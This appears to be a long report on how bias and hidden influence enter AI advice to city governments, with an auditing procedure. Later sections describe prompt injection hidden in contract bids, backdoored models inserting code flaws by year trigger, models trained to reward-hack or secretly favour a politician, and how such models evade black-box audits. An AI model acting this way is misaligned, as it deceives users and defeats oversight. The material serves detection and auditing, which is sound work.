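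The evidence that knowing more about AI helps people resist biased advice is weaker than the mayor experiment's abstract suggests. Fisher and colleagues found a weak link between higher self-rated knowledge of AI and less influence from the biased models, clearest among Democrats judging conservative topics. But the published analysis shows only that people who said they knew more about AI ended up further to the left on average, whichever version of the model they used. That would count as resistance to the conservative model, but not to the liberal one. The estimated effects of both biased models hardly changed when the researchers took AI knowledge into account. Training may still help staff catch invented figures, but the experiment provides little evidence that it protects them from a model's political lean.

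Every participant in the mayor experiment made a decision before asking for advice, and the biased advice still moved them. Deciding first may have reduced the effect, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because no group saw the advice first. If a mayor writes down her first decision, her staff can see whether she later changes it. For example, if she writes that education should get $3 million and then proposes $2.4 million, they can ask what changed her mind and check that argument.

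A mayor could also ask two advisers with opposite leans, though none of these experiments tested this. In the mayor experiment, the two biased models moved people in opposite directions, so their effects might partly cancel out. But selective adherence suggests that a mayor could follow the adviser she already agrees with and feel more certain afterwards. The two memos should be about the same length, since the one with more claims may otherwise be more persuasive for that reason alone. Both advisers could also leave out the same option. For example, if they argue about whether schools or police should get the spare money, neither might mention saving it.

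There is somewhat better evidence that having to answer for a decision helps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and notes that this matters for decision makers who are elected or in the public eye. But a mayor can only be held to account for how she used the advice if others can see what the advice was. If the chatbot's memo stays in her aide's files, voters can judge the budget but not whether she accepted the advice too easily.

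One of the randomised experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also gives some support for limiting how much the AI writes. Shorter, slower messages cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points out of roughly 14. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Even then, the AI remained as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, and in the mayor experiment replies of fewer than six sentences were enough to change budget allocations. A limit of one page and ten claims, each with a source, would still make the advice much easier to check.

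## Where hidden influence can come from

In the mayor experiment, researchers wrote the chatbot's bias into its instructions. In a real city, advice can become biased in several other ways, most of which require no bad intent. A designer may choose a poor measure, or some districts may supply less data than others. Suppliers have their own interests. LLMs learn political leanings in training, and staff or outsiders can add text that steers an answer. A model could also have a hidden objective, though there seems to be no documented case of this in a city government.

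### New York's fire companies

In 1968 New York City and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known mainly for military work, set up a joint institute to study the city's problems with mathematical models. The fire department urgently needed help because alarms had nearly doubled in five years, from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while its resources had hardly grown. Green and Kolesar (2004) tell the story from the modellers' side in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, since Kolesar worked on the project.

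The department wanted to know how many fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) each area should have. The researchers openly used response time as a proxy for deaths, injuries and property damage. The summary of *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) lists the use of such proxies among the issues the paper covers. In a later article, quoted in Thomson (2012), the team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

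Their main formula was simple:

average response time = k × √(area / (companies − companies already busy))

Here k depends on how fast the engines drive. Because of the square root, an area needs four times as many available companies to halve the response time.

The modellers sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes, from valuable commercial districts to streets of small frame houses, and tried to even out response times within each class. An area with faster responses than others in its class could lose a fire company. From 1975 a second model selected which firehouse to close by estimating travel times after each possible closure and finding the one that left the lowest average travel time.

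This sounds fair, but it can point to the wrong district. Suppose two districts are in the same hazard class, and k is two minutes a mile:

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 9 square miles | 9 square miles |
| Companies (usually busy) | 9 (2) | 4 (0) |
| Fires a year | 900 | 100 |
| Average response time | 2.3 min | 3.0 min |
| Added delay per fire if one company closes | 11 s | 28 s |
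| Added delay over all fires in a year | 164 min | 46 min |

Evening out response times means closing a company in the busy district, because service there would still be faster than in the quiet one. But that closure adds more than three times as much total delay as one in the quiet district, because it affects nine times as many fires. Thomson explains that this pattern is common because cities put companies where the fires are. Responses there are fast as a result, so those neighbourhoods look over-served when money runs short.

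In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies, moved seven others and began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the project's own account, put the savings at more than $5 million a year. As the city's finances worsened, the mayor's office asked for more closures. By 1978, according to Green and Kolesar, the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

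### The critics and the modellers' defence

The best-known critics are the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace. Their *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, argues that the cuts fell mostly on poor, crowded, minority neighbourhoods such as Brownsville and the South Bronx, and set off an epidemic of building fires.

They also list what the models left out. Response time ended when the truck reached the alarm box, but getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. The team had timed about 2,000 responses by 15 units, of which 11 were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine company. Averages over large areas also hid the places where fires were most frequent.

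The defenders' first answer is that RAND did not make the decisions. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, who defends the fire chief John O'Hagan, argues that RAND "was not in the room" when officials chose the closures. Her paper, *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, rebuts a book that, according to New Politics, accused O'Hagan of using RAND's analysis to justify closing companies while the Bronx burned. The Wallaces, by contrast, call one of the models the sole basis for the first closures. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says that New York's changes rested "partially" on its analysis, and Green and Kolesar acknowledge that some of the other considerations were overtly political. The models probably narrowed the list, and officials chose from it.

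Wolfe also points out that the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost only five between 1965 and 1977. But that period includes 1968, when an arbitration case brought by the firefighters' unions forced the city to open 16 companies in its poorest areas. The Bronx could have had a net gain over the whole period even if it lost companies after the models came into use. Wolfe's other figures are stronger evidence. Of the 12 busy units central to the book's argument, five moved within their borough instead of closing, and four of those moved less than a mile. Fire deaths in the city fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, although the city was also losing residents.

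The modellers have also defended their measurements. Green and Kolesar describe how the team timed fire engines despite objections from firefighters, some of whom threw the stopwatches against firehouse walls. They report that data from other cities later supported the travel-time formula. In their 1980 reply to the Wallaces, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, the modellers complained that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations.

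The closures were probably not the main reason the Bronx burned. Bench Ansfield's 2025 book *Born in Flames*, reviewed in Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, blames landlords who hired arsonists to collect insurance money. Public housing, which earned nobody an insurance payout, hardly burned, and fires declined once reforms made arson less profitable. Having fewer fire companies could still have let those fires spread further, but none of these accounts shows how much further.

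The objection to the measure doesn't depend on that dispute. Even with formulas that predict travel time perfectly, a city can close the wrong company if travel time is a poor guide to how many lives and homes will be lost. The modellers had published their assumption that it was a good guide, but residents and politicians heard mostly the result. The Wallaces write that local politicians supported the cuts after hearing that response times would barely change. People could easily have taken this to mean that safety would barely change.

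Every advisory system contains assumptions like this. Green Light, for example, uses vehicle stops as a measure of traffic flow. These assumptions become visible when somebody asks how much the measured quantity matters to the real goal and nobody knows. According to the Wallaces, the modeller Edward Ignall asked his colleagues in a memo what a minute of response time was worth. A later RAND model at least made one choice explicit by letting fire chiefs set how much weight to give to lowering the citywide average response time and how much to making response times equal across districts.

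New York kept using average response times to help decide which fire companies to close. It closed six in 2003 and listed 20 more for closure in 2011. Thomson found that 21 of these 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

### Districts that report less

RAND's timing sample also had a gap in its data. A more common gap in city data is in residents' complaints. Software that ranks streets for repair by the number of complaints in effect ranks them by the number of problems multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one.

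Suppose two districts each have 100 fallen branches. Residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, and the city divides its crews in proportion to the reports. The first district gets two-thirds of the crews for half of the branches. Its residents see that reporting works, so they may report more next year, while people in the other district may give up. The division of crews would then become more unequal even if each district still had 100 fallen branches.

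*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimated reporting rates in New York and Chicago. It compared how likely residents were to report an incident once it had happened, so that districts with fewer problems weren't mistaken for districts that reported less. People reported dangerous problems at substantially higher rates, but rates also varied between neighbourhoods. The researchers concluded that allocating services by reports alone would be inefficient and inequitable. New York's parks department has been using the estimates.

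Phone and vehicle data could have similar gaps, though the evidence is thinner. A small sample of phones can give a good estimate of the average delay at a junction if the sample is typical, but it is less useful for counting travellers. Where fewer drivers use a mapping app, a busy junction can look quiet and get lower priority for signal retiming. People waiting at a bus stop may not appear in the data at all.

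Some effect of this kind is likely in any city that sets priorities from complaints or app data. It shows up in districts where reported need is low but inspectors find poor conditions. A city can check for it by sending inspectors to the same number of randomly chosen streets in each district and comparing what they find with the complaints.

### Denver's number-plate cameras

A city can also own a system without knowing everything it does. Denver's police began using cameras from Flock Safety in 2024 to photograph number plates, mainly to find stolen cars and missing people. The product's national look-up let police forces elsewhere search Denver's records. Denverite (2026) reported that city officials did not know this for months.

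Between June 2024 and April 2025, outside agencies ran more than 1,400 immigration-related searches that covered Denver's 111 cameras, according to police logs described in Colorado Newsline's *Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs*. A national search goes through every participating network, so the number doesn't show how often these searches found a plate photographed in Denver. CPR News' *Out-of-state cops had access to Denver license plate data for immigration cases* (2025) reported that journalists who checked national records found no evidence that anyone had used Denver's data in an immigration case.

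Flock describes the look-up as a simple setting that a police force can switch on or off, according to the Denver Gazette. Denver's police quietly switched it off in April 2025, shortly before the city council rejected a two-year extension of the contract. A company spokesperson told Sentinel Colorado that the log of searches had "worked as intended", because it let people see what was happening and the police then ended it. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in Axios' *Denver license plate readers raise mass surveillance concerns* (2025) that anyone who doesn't trust the police to follow the rules has a problem with the police, not with Flock.

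This defence is partly right, because without a log there would have been no evidence. But the log helped only once somebody read it, and by then the searches had gone on for about ten months. A log also can't show what another agency did with the results. In nearby Boulder, which had the look-up on until June 2025, a police spokesperson told Boulder Reporting Lab (2025) that the department could not speak for how other agencies used Flock.

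Other police forces said they had not realised they were sharing data with the federal border agency, and Flock paused its federal pilot projects, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Denverite writes that the company appeared to have concealed a programme that helped federal agents search its records. If so, the problem was more than a setting that local officials had overlooked.

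Denver's case is good evidence that officials can run a widely used product without knowing about one of its main functions. It isn't hidden influence in the strict sense, because number-plate cameras don't advise anyone. But a budget or traffic system could also have settings officials don't know about, such as one that sends the city's data to the supplier or leaves certain options out of a ranking.

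Suppliers also have ordinary commercial interests. In Jacksonville's subsidised pilot, for example, they stood to win a longer contract. Evidence of a supplier slanting a city's budget advice is hard to find, but the incentive to do so is common. A city should look more closely if the advice keeps recommending the supplier's own products, or if the log shows users or data transfers that no employee can explain.

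### A political lean learned in training

An LLM can pick up political leanings that nobody chose from its training text and from the people who then rate its answers. Most measurements so far have found a lean to the left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several, including a 2025 test by the company Promptfoo with 2,500 political statements, in which every leading model scored left of centre.

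Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared each model's answers to 1,540 questions from surveys of the American public with those of Democrats and Republicans. All six models were closer to the Democrats on most questions. Depending on the model, the share was 57 to 63 percent of all questions and 75 to 82 percent of the 293 that divided the parties most.

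The researchers then added one sentence in which the person asking gave a political identity. The table shows the results for the 500 most divisive questions:

| Identity of the person asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

So a model that leans left by default can lean right for a conservative. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user. When the researchers asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, without saying who the questioner was, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore think part of the usual left lean comes from models treating an anonymous questioner as a left-leaning academic.

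That explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers warn that what a model reports about its reasoning may not match how it produces answers. They also rely on the finding that models further to the left by default moved further right for a conservative. This is weak evidence because there were only six models, and because the default score is part of both quantities being compared, which tends to produce such a pattern anyway.

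The political lean that matters to a mayor's office is the one in the answers to its own questions. An aide who writes "as a conservative mayor's office, we want your view" may get the mayor's own opinions back with better arguments. A budget analyst who gives no hint of politics will probably get answers that reflect the AI's default lean. In both cases, the advice can seem reasonable to the reader.

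How much this affects a budget is unknown. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* points out that most studies test models with questionnaires designed for people rather than with tasks that officials do. A model's lean on gun control or abortion is weak evidence of whether it would rank flood drains above bus lanes, though it might affect a choice between police overtime and youth centres. Results also change with the topic, the wording and the local context, according to research cited in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The newest models in Törnberg and Schimmel's test date from 2025, so a city using a later one can't assume it has the same lean.

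LLM advice is therefore likely to have some lean in nearly every city that uses it, but the lean may be too small to matter in most tasks. It shows when changing a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the asker's party, changes the answer to a budget question. The next section explains how to test for this.

### Instructions from the people who set up the system

Most chatbot products let the organisation that installs them add standing instructions, which the software sends to the model with every question. The organisation might use these to request plain English or the city's accounting terms. It can also use them to tell the model to favour a particular option, and the employee asking the question usually doesn't see the instructions.

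The mayor experiment is the best evidence that such instructions work, because they were the only difference between its three advisers. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that the instructions needn't be long or extreme, since one sentence about the asker's politics reversed the models' lean. Naming an employer, the conservative Heritage Foundation or the liberal Center for American Progress, had a similar but smaller effect. A standing instruction that only describes the mayor's office could therefore act as a political cue, even if nobody intended it.

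The person who adds an instruction to the AI assistant may well work for the mayor. Suppose an aide writes, "The mayor has promised not to raise taxes. Emphasise savings." This makes sense for drafting the mayor's speeches. But if the finance department uses the same assistant to prepare options for the council, those options may leave out a tax rise without anyone having rejected it. Two years later, the assistant may still receive the instruction with every question, even if the aide has left and the promise has lapsed.

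Any assistant that a city has customised almost certainly has instructions of some kind, though most are probably harmless. They are the easiest source of influence to check, because they are written in ordinary language. A councillor can ask for the full text, the name of the person who wrote it and the date of the last change. If the supplier refuses to show the text, the city can't know what instructions its assistant has been given.

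### Text planted in documents

An LLM receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably tell them apart. If a document contains a sentence addressed to the LLM, the LLM may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection and have shown it many times in tests.

City governments read many documents from people who want something. The mayor of Dallas has suggested using software to read bids for city contracts. A bidder could then include text meant to make the software's summary more favourable, hidden so that an employee skimming the file would miss it. Lobbyists, grant applicants and members of the public could do the same in their reports, applications and comments.

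The risk of hidden influence is highest where outsiders supply the text that a model reads, money depends on the result and nobody reads the original documents. The risk is low for a model that reads only the city's own ledger. There seems to be little public evidence that anyone has successfully influenced a city budget this way, but a successful attempt might go unnoticed.

A bid may contain hidden instructions to the model if the summary praises the bidder for qualities the visible document never mentions, or if the ranking of the other bidders changes when staff remove that bidder's file. Staff can check by comparing the page they see with all the text the software extracted from it. Hidden instructions can do less harm if the model only summarises documents and a person scores the bids from the originals.

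### A hidden objective in the model

The influences described so far can arise in a model that has no aim of its own. A model with a hidden objective, by contrast, would consistently steer its answers towards a goal that its users, and perhaps its developers, didn't know about.

Experiments have shown that a model can conceal such behaviour. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported training LLMs to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A test that used only the earlier year would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

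The researchers put the behaviour there on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can survive training and go undetected in ordinary tests, but not that commercial models have acquired a political or financial goal by themselves. For a city today, a hidden objective is possible, but there is no known case, and it should rank as a much lower concern than a badly chosen measure or a forgotten instruction.

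A councillor who suspects hidden influence should first rule out simpler causes. If a system recommends more police spending in every budget, it may have standing instructions to do so, its scoring weights may favour police spending, or the police may have submitted better-written requests. The model may also have an ordinary bias towards police spending, which would show up in much the same way whenever the subject is policing.

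To show that a model has a hidden objective, investigators would need to find the same bias in many repeated runs with clean instructions and documents. They would also need to show that the bias serves one goal across quite different tasks, preferably with evidence from inside the model or its training. A strange answer, or even a chatbot's statement that it has a secret goal, isn't enough. Developers have begun to run audits for such objectives, and a city would almost certainly need their help.

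### How a small lean grows across many cities

A bias of two percentage points in an AI's advice is hard to notice in one city's budget, and many human advisers are more biased, but it matters more when the same bias affects many cities.

Suppose 100 cities each have $10 million to divide. If each has its own adviser, who typically misjudges the police share by two points in one direction or the other, each city puts about $200,000 in the wrong place. Across all 100 cities, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical net error of

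$200,000 × √100 = $2 million

If all the cities use one model that favours the police by two points, nothing cancels:

$200,000 × 100 = $20 million

The total shift is ten times as large, though no single city is worse off than before.

A small bias in the advice can also decide close votes. Suppose 100 councils must choose between police overtime and youth centres, and their preferences are normally distributed around indifference with a standard deviation of ten points. A two-point push towards the police would switch about eight of them from youth centres to police overtime, and each decision would look like an ordinary close vote.

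An omission in one model can spread to many places, as happened with the New York institute's model for allocating police patrol cars. The model went to more than 40 American police departments, to cities in Canada and the Netherlands, and to Israel's national force. It did not properly represent calls that need more than one car, which made up over 30 percent of calls in New York. This hardly mattered while patrol cars were plentiful, but after New York cut its patrols in the late 1970s, the police found that the model significantly underestimated delays. Any other department that had used it to plan deep cuts could have underestimated delays too, though most had checked parts of the model against local data.

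The institute's fire models also spread to Denver, where they led to a plan for five fewer fire companies, according to RAND's *An Analysis of the Deployment of Fire-Fighting Resources in Denver, Colorado*. Today's products can spread much further. Langley told Axios that more than 6,000 cities use Flock's technology, so a single default setting can affect thousands of cities.

Buying from different suppliers gives only limited protection, because their models can share the same bias. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every LLM it tested leaned left to a similar degree, and suggests that they may all draw on similar training text. All six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's test also leaned the same way. If two chatbots give a mayor the same answer, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between two people.

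One advantage of sharing a model is that a correction can spread as easily as the error. When Green later built a version of the patrol-car model that allowed for several cars per call, RAND distributed it to 46 police departments. But someone had to find the error first, and New York did because its police compared the model's predictions with actual delays.

### Whether open debate would correct it

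One view is that hidden influence matters much less in public decisions than in private ones, because city politics is full of people with opposing interests and someone is likely to object to a slanted budget. If a model's budget favours the police, supporters of libraries will complain, and the council can change the figures.

Denver offers some support. After nearly a year of criticism, the mayor's administration moved to replace Flock with Axon, which has no national database. In March 2026 council members delayed the vote on a $150,000 contract and questioned staff about data security, camera locations and the city's power to resist federal demands. Parents in Boston also defeated the new school times within weeks. Public pressure changed both technical decisions, which officials had at first defended.

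But people had something definite to oppose. Boston published each school's new starting time, and Denver's critics had logs showing the number of searches. Nobody has the same reason to object to a budget that gives parks 11 percent instead of 13.

Debate also corrects some errors more readily than others. The Wallaces write that New York often reopened fire companies in white or integrated middle-class neighbourhoods because residents there had the political influence and the experts to fight the closures. Poorer areas mostly lost their fire companies. The models' analysis also helped the city defeat lawsuits from the firefighters' union and affected neighbourhoods. To challenge the numbers, opponents needed someone who could recalculate them.

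If the mayor's aide, a councillor and the local reporter all ask the same model what is missing from the budget, they may all overlook the same thing. Sycophancy might restore some balance, since a conservative councillor and a progressive one may get opposite answers from the same chatbot, but only if they told it their politics. Even then, neither would learn of an option that every answer leaves out.

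## Testing an AI adviser for hidden influence

A city can test an AI adviser by giving it the same budget question many times, changing one detail that shouldn't matter, and comparing the answers. This doesn't require access to the model's internals. Such tests are fairly good at finding a bias that affects ordinary answers, but much worse at exposing a goal that somebody has trained the model to hide.

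### A procedure for a city auditor

The auditor should test the same product that the budget office uses, with the same standing instructions.

1. Before anyone sees the advice, the mayor's office writes down its goals, their weights and the options it expects to consider. The auditor writes down which details the test will change and how large a shift would matter, for example two percentage points.
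2. The auditor takes a real task from last year's budget and runs it many times, each time in a new conversation, with one detail changed in half of the runs.
3. A second model and a human analyst do the same task. The analyst must not see any AI answer first.
4. The auditor looks for options and arguments that the advice leaves out.
5. The auditor reads the most extreme answers in full, as well as calculating averages.
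6. Staff save every prompt, document, standing instruction and answer, with the date, the settings and the model's version.
7. The auditor repeats the test whenever the supplier updates the model or someone at the city edits the instructions. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the city can repeat it every few months.

Writing down the mayor's weights and the auditor's pass threshold before the test keeps the results from influencing either. A mayor who has already read a ranking based on a 60 percent weight may find 60 percent natural, and an auditor who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that makes the software pass or fail.

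### Changing one detail at a time

A paired test keeps the figures, wording and documents the same and changes only one detail, such as the mayor's party. If the share of the budget that the AI adviser recommends for the police then changes by more than chance would explain, mentioning the party caused the change.

| Detail changed | What a shift might mean | When a shift could be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
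| Mayor's party | The advice follows the reader's politics | Staff asked for a draft that fits the mayor's programme |
| District | Money follows a neighbourhood's reputation | The name carries real information, such as a history of floods |
| Supplier | The model favours well-known companies | The company has a public record of failed contracts |
| Department | The model prefers one type of service | The departments do different work, so a dollar buys different things |

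Using invented names for districts and suppliers rules out most of the reasonable explanations for a difference in the model's advice, because the model has no outside information about those names. The auditor still needs some runs with real names, since tests with fictional companies won't reveal a bias towards a real one.

When the model compares two bids, the auditor should have it score each bid under both bidders' names. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses this design to test LLMs that grade text. Suppose the first bid scores 70 under the name Acme, and the second scores 60 under the name Birch. With the names swapped, the first bid scores 66 and the second scores 64. The name Acme therefore adds four points to either bid compared with Birch, and the first bid leads by six on average. Some of those six points could come from being first on the page, so the auditor should also reverse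 the order.

Naming a statement's source can greatly change how an LLM judges it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four LLMs rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political and social topics. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 ratings. When no source was named, the average agreement between any two models was above 90 percent. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed with them less. For one statement supporting Taiwan's independence, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner went from 85 percent agreement to zero. An auditor who tested only statements without a named source would have missed this effect.

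The test should use a real budget task, not a political questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 LLMs a Swiss voting questionnaire and found the usual lean to the left. But when nine leading models were asked to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, their questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. In a budget, such a model might favour existing programmes over new ones. A test that changes only the party wouldn't reveal this, but the auditor could check for it by describing the same youth centre as a current service in one version and a new proposal in the other.

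AI companies run paired tests too, but for general conversation. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes how Anthropic compares its model's answers to prompts written from opposing political viewpoints. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, most of which probably have nothing to do with politics, so it is of little use to a budget office.

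### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs needed depends on how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked each of four LLMs to divide a national social budget among 12 areas, six times for Spain and six times for Germany. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.71 points. Grok gave social inclusion in Germany exactly 5 percent every time. Variation can also differ between tasks for the same model, so the auditor should measure it on the city's own task with perhaps 20 trial runs.

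Suppose the share for one department varies with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the city wants to detect a shift of 3 points. In the formula, s is the standard deviation and d is the shift:

runs in each arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

An arm is the set of runs that use one version of the prompt. The 1.96 sets the 5 percent significance level, which means that if the detail has no effect, the test will still report a shift one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test will find a true shift of 3 points four times out of five. With the city's numbers:

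2 × 7.84 × 36 / 9 = 62.7

The auditor therefore needs about 63 runs in each arm, or 126 in total. Software can send these automatically.

Smaller shifts take many more runs to detect because the formula divides by the square of d. With a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a one-point shift would take 565 runs in each arm. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, about seven runs in each arm would be enough to detect a 3-point shift. An aide who tries each version six times, with a standard deviation of 6 points, can reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more, and most of the differences she notices will be due to chance.

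Testing many departments at once makes false alarms more likely. If the AI has no real effect on any of 12 departments and the results are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant shift at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent. The auditor can choose one department in advance or demand stronger evidence for each. Demanding stronger evidence by dividing the 5 percent level by 12 raises the number of runs needed in each arm to about 110.

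If all 63 runs use the same prompt, the wording of one sentence could also skew every result. It is safer to write 21 versions of the request, as different employees might phrase it, and use each version three times in each arm.

### A clear shift can still be justified

Suppose the model gives the police an average of 31.0 percent of the budget when the prompt names one party and 34.2 percent when it names the other. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, or about $320,000 in a $10 million budget. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the auditor still has to decide whether the model did anything wrong.

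A statistical test can show that changing the district in a request changes the AI's advice, but not whether the cause is prejudice or a relevant difference between the districts. For example, an auditor might replace "Northside" with "Riverside" and find that the share for flood drains rises by four points. But the documents supplied with the request include an inspection report that dates Riverside's pipes to the 1920s, so a good human analyst would also have recommended more money for the drains.

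The auditor can find out by also swapping the district names in the inspection report, so that the old pipes belong to whichever district the request concerns. If the four-point shift disappears, the pipes explain it, but if it remains, something about the name itself is causing it. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* describes a more systematic method, in which software changes parts of a prompt to find the ones that trigger a political leaning. A city could do the same with its standing instructions by removing one sentence at a time.

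Influence from the mayor's party is harder to judge, because advice that follows the party's positions is appropriate in a draft of the mayor's own programme but not in a comparison of options for the council. Testers settle which kind of advice the city wanted by checking the goals that the mayor's office wrote down beforehand.

### What a second model and a human analyst add

A second model is most useful when its answer differs from the first model's. In Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's experiment, GPT-4o allocated 7.9 percent of the Spanish budget to pensions and Claude allocated 25.6 percent. An official who saw both numbers would want to know why they differed.

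Agreement between models is weaker evidence. Claude, from an American company, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one, proposed the most similar budgets of any pair, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain. All four models also gave housing about four times its usual share of European social spending.

Different models make the same mistakes in other fields too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Combining more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*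 (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

The human analyst works without seeing the AI's answer because people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have already seen. She has leanings too, so her budget is only another point of comparison, and the auditor should ask her to explain each large difference from the AI's version. Often the difference will come from a fact that one of them missed.

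None of these comparisons provides a neutral budget, because none exists. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compared the models' budgets with actual European spending and concluded that the models underfunded pensions by a factor of nearly three. But the reference shares they list add up to nearly 100 percent without education, justice or the environment, which the models also had to fund, so some of the gap must come from this mismatch. Even a perfectly matched reference would show only what governments spend now, much of it because of promises they made decades ago. Similarly, a city that uses last year's budget as its standard will count every new idea as a bias.

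### Looking for what is missing

To count omissions, the auditor can record whether each answer in the paired test mentions a tax rise, the use of reserves or a delay to a capital project. If a tax rise appears in 60 percent of the answers for one party and 30 percent for the other, about 40 runs for each party are enough to detect the difference.

That comparison won't reveal an option that every answer leaves out, so the auditor also has to check the answers against the list of options written at the start, the analyst's budget, and the departments' original requests. She can then add any missing option to the prompt and see how highly the model ranks it.

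In the European budget experiment, care for unaccompanied child migrants and programmes against human trafficking stayed at about 1 percent or less, even though the prompt required an amount for each. If a model could choose its own budget headings, it could easily leave out such small services, and a reader would see nothing obviously wrong with the budget.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

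Researchers test auditing methods by planting a known problem in a model and seeing whether someone else can find it. This has worked well for numerical models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built 32 models that predict the outcome of a stroke and put a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. They set the rules for judging success before the audit began. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only send in patient data and read the predictions. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models.

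The LLM also reported many other problems. Of the reports that the researchers could check, 60 percent failed. Most of these described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A city that asks an LLM to audit its revenue forecast should therefore expect a long list and check each item. The method suits forecasts and scoring formulas well because each has a fixed set of inputs that an auditor can vary one by one.

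An LLM adviser accepts any text, so nobody can test every input. In the best-known audit of an LLM, from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to earn high scores from the system that had graded its answers in training, even by exploiting that system's flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three uncovered it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only query it. Asking the model directly about its objective did not work under realistic conditions.

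Later studies used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the same puzzle in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when researchers ran many agents and combined their findings. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving the puzzle, but a city normally has neither kind of tool.

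*AuditBench* covers a wider range of problems. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Most office chatbots don't let users prompt them this way. For the hardest models, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger auditor might do better.

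Of these studies, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) is the closest to what a city would fear most. The researchers trained models to secretly favour one politician by encouraging users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would help him. The models otherwise behaved normally. Auditors who could only query the models tried five techniques, including direct questions, and detected nothing until they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, each technique's detection rate was between 0 and 17 percent.

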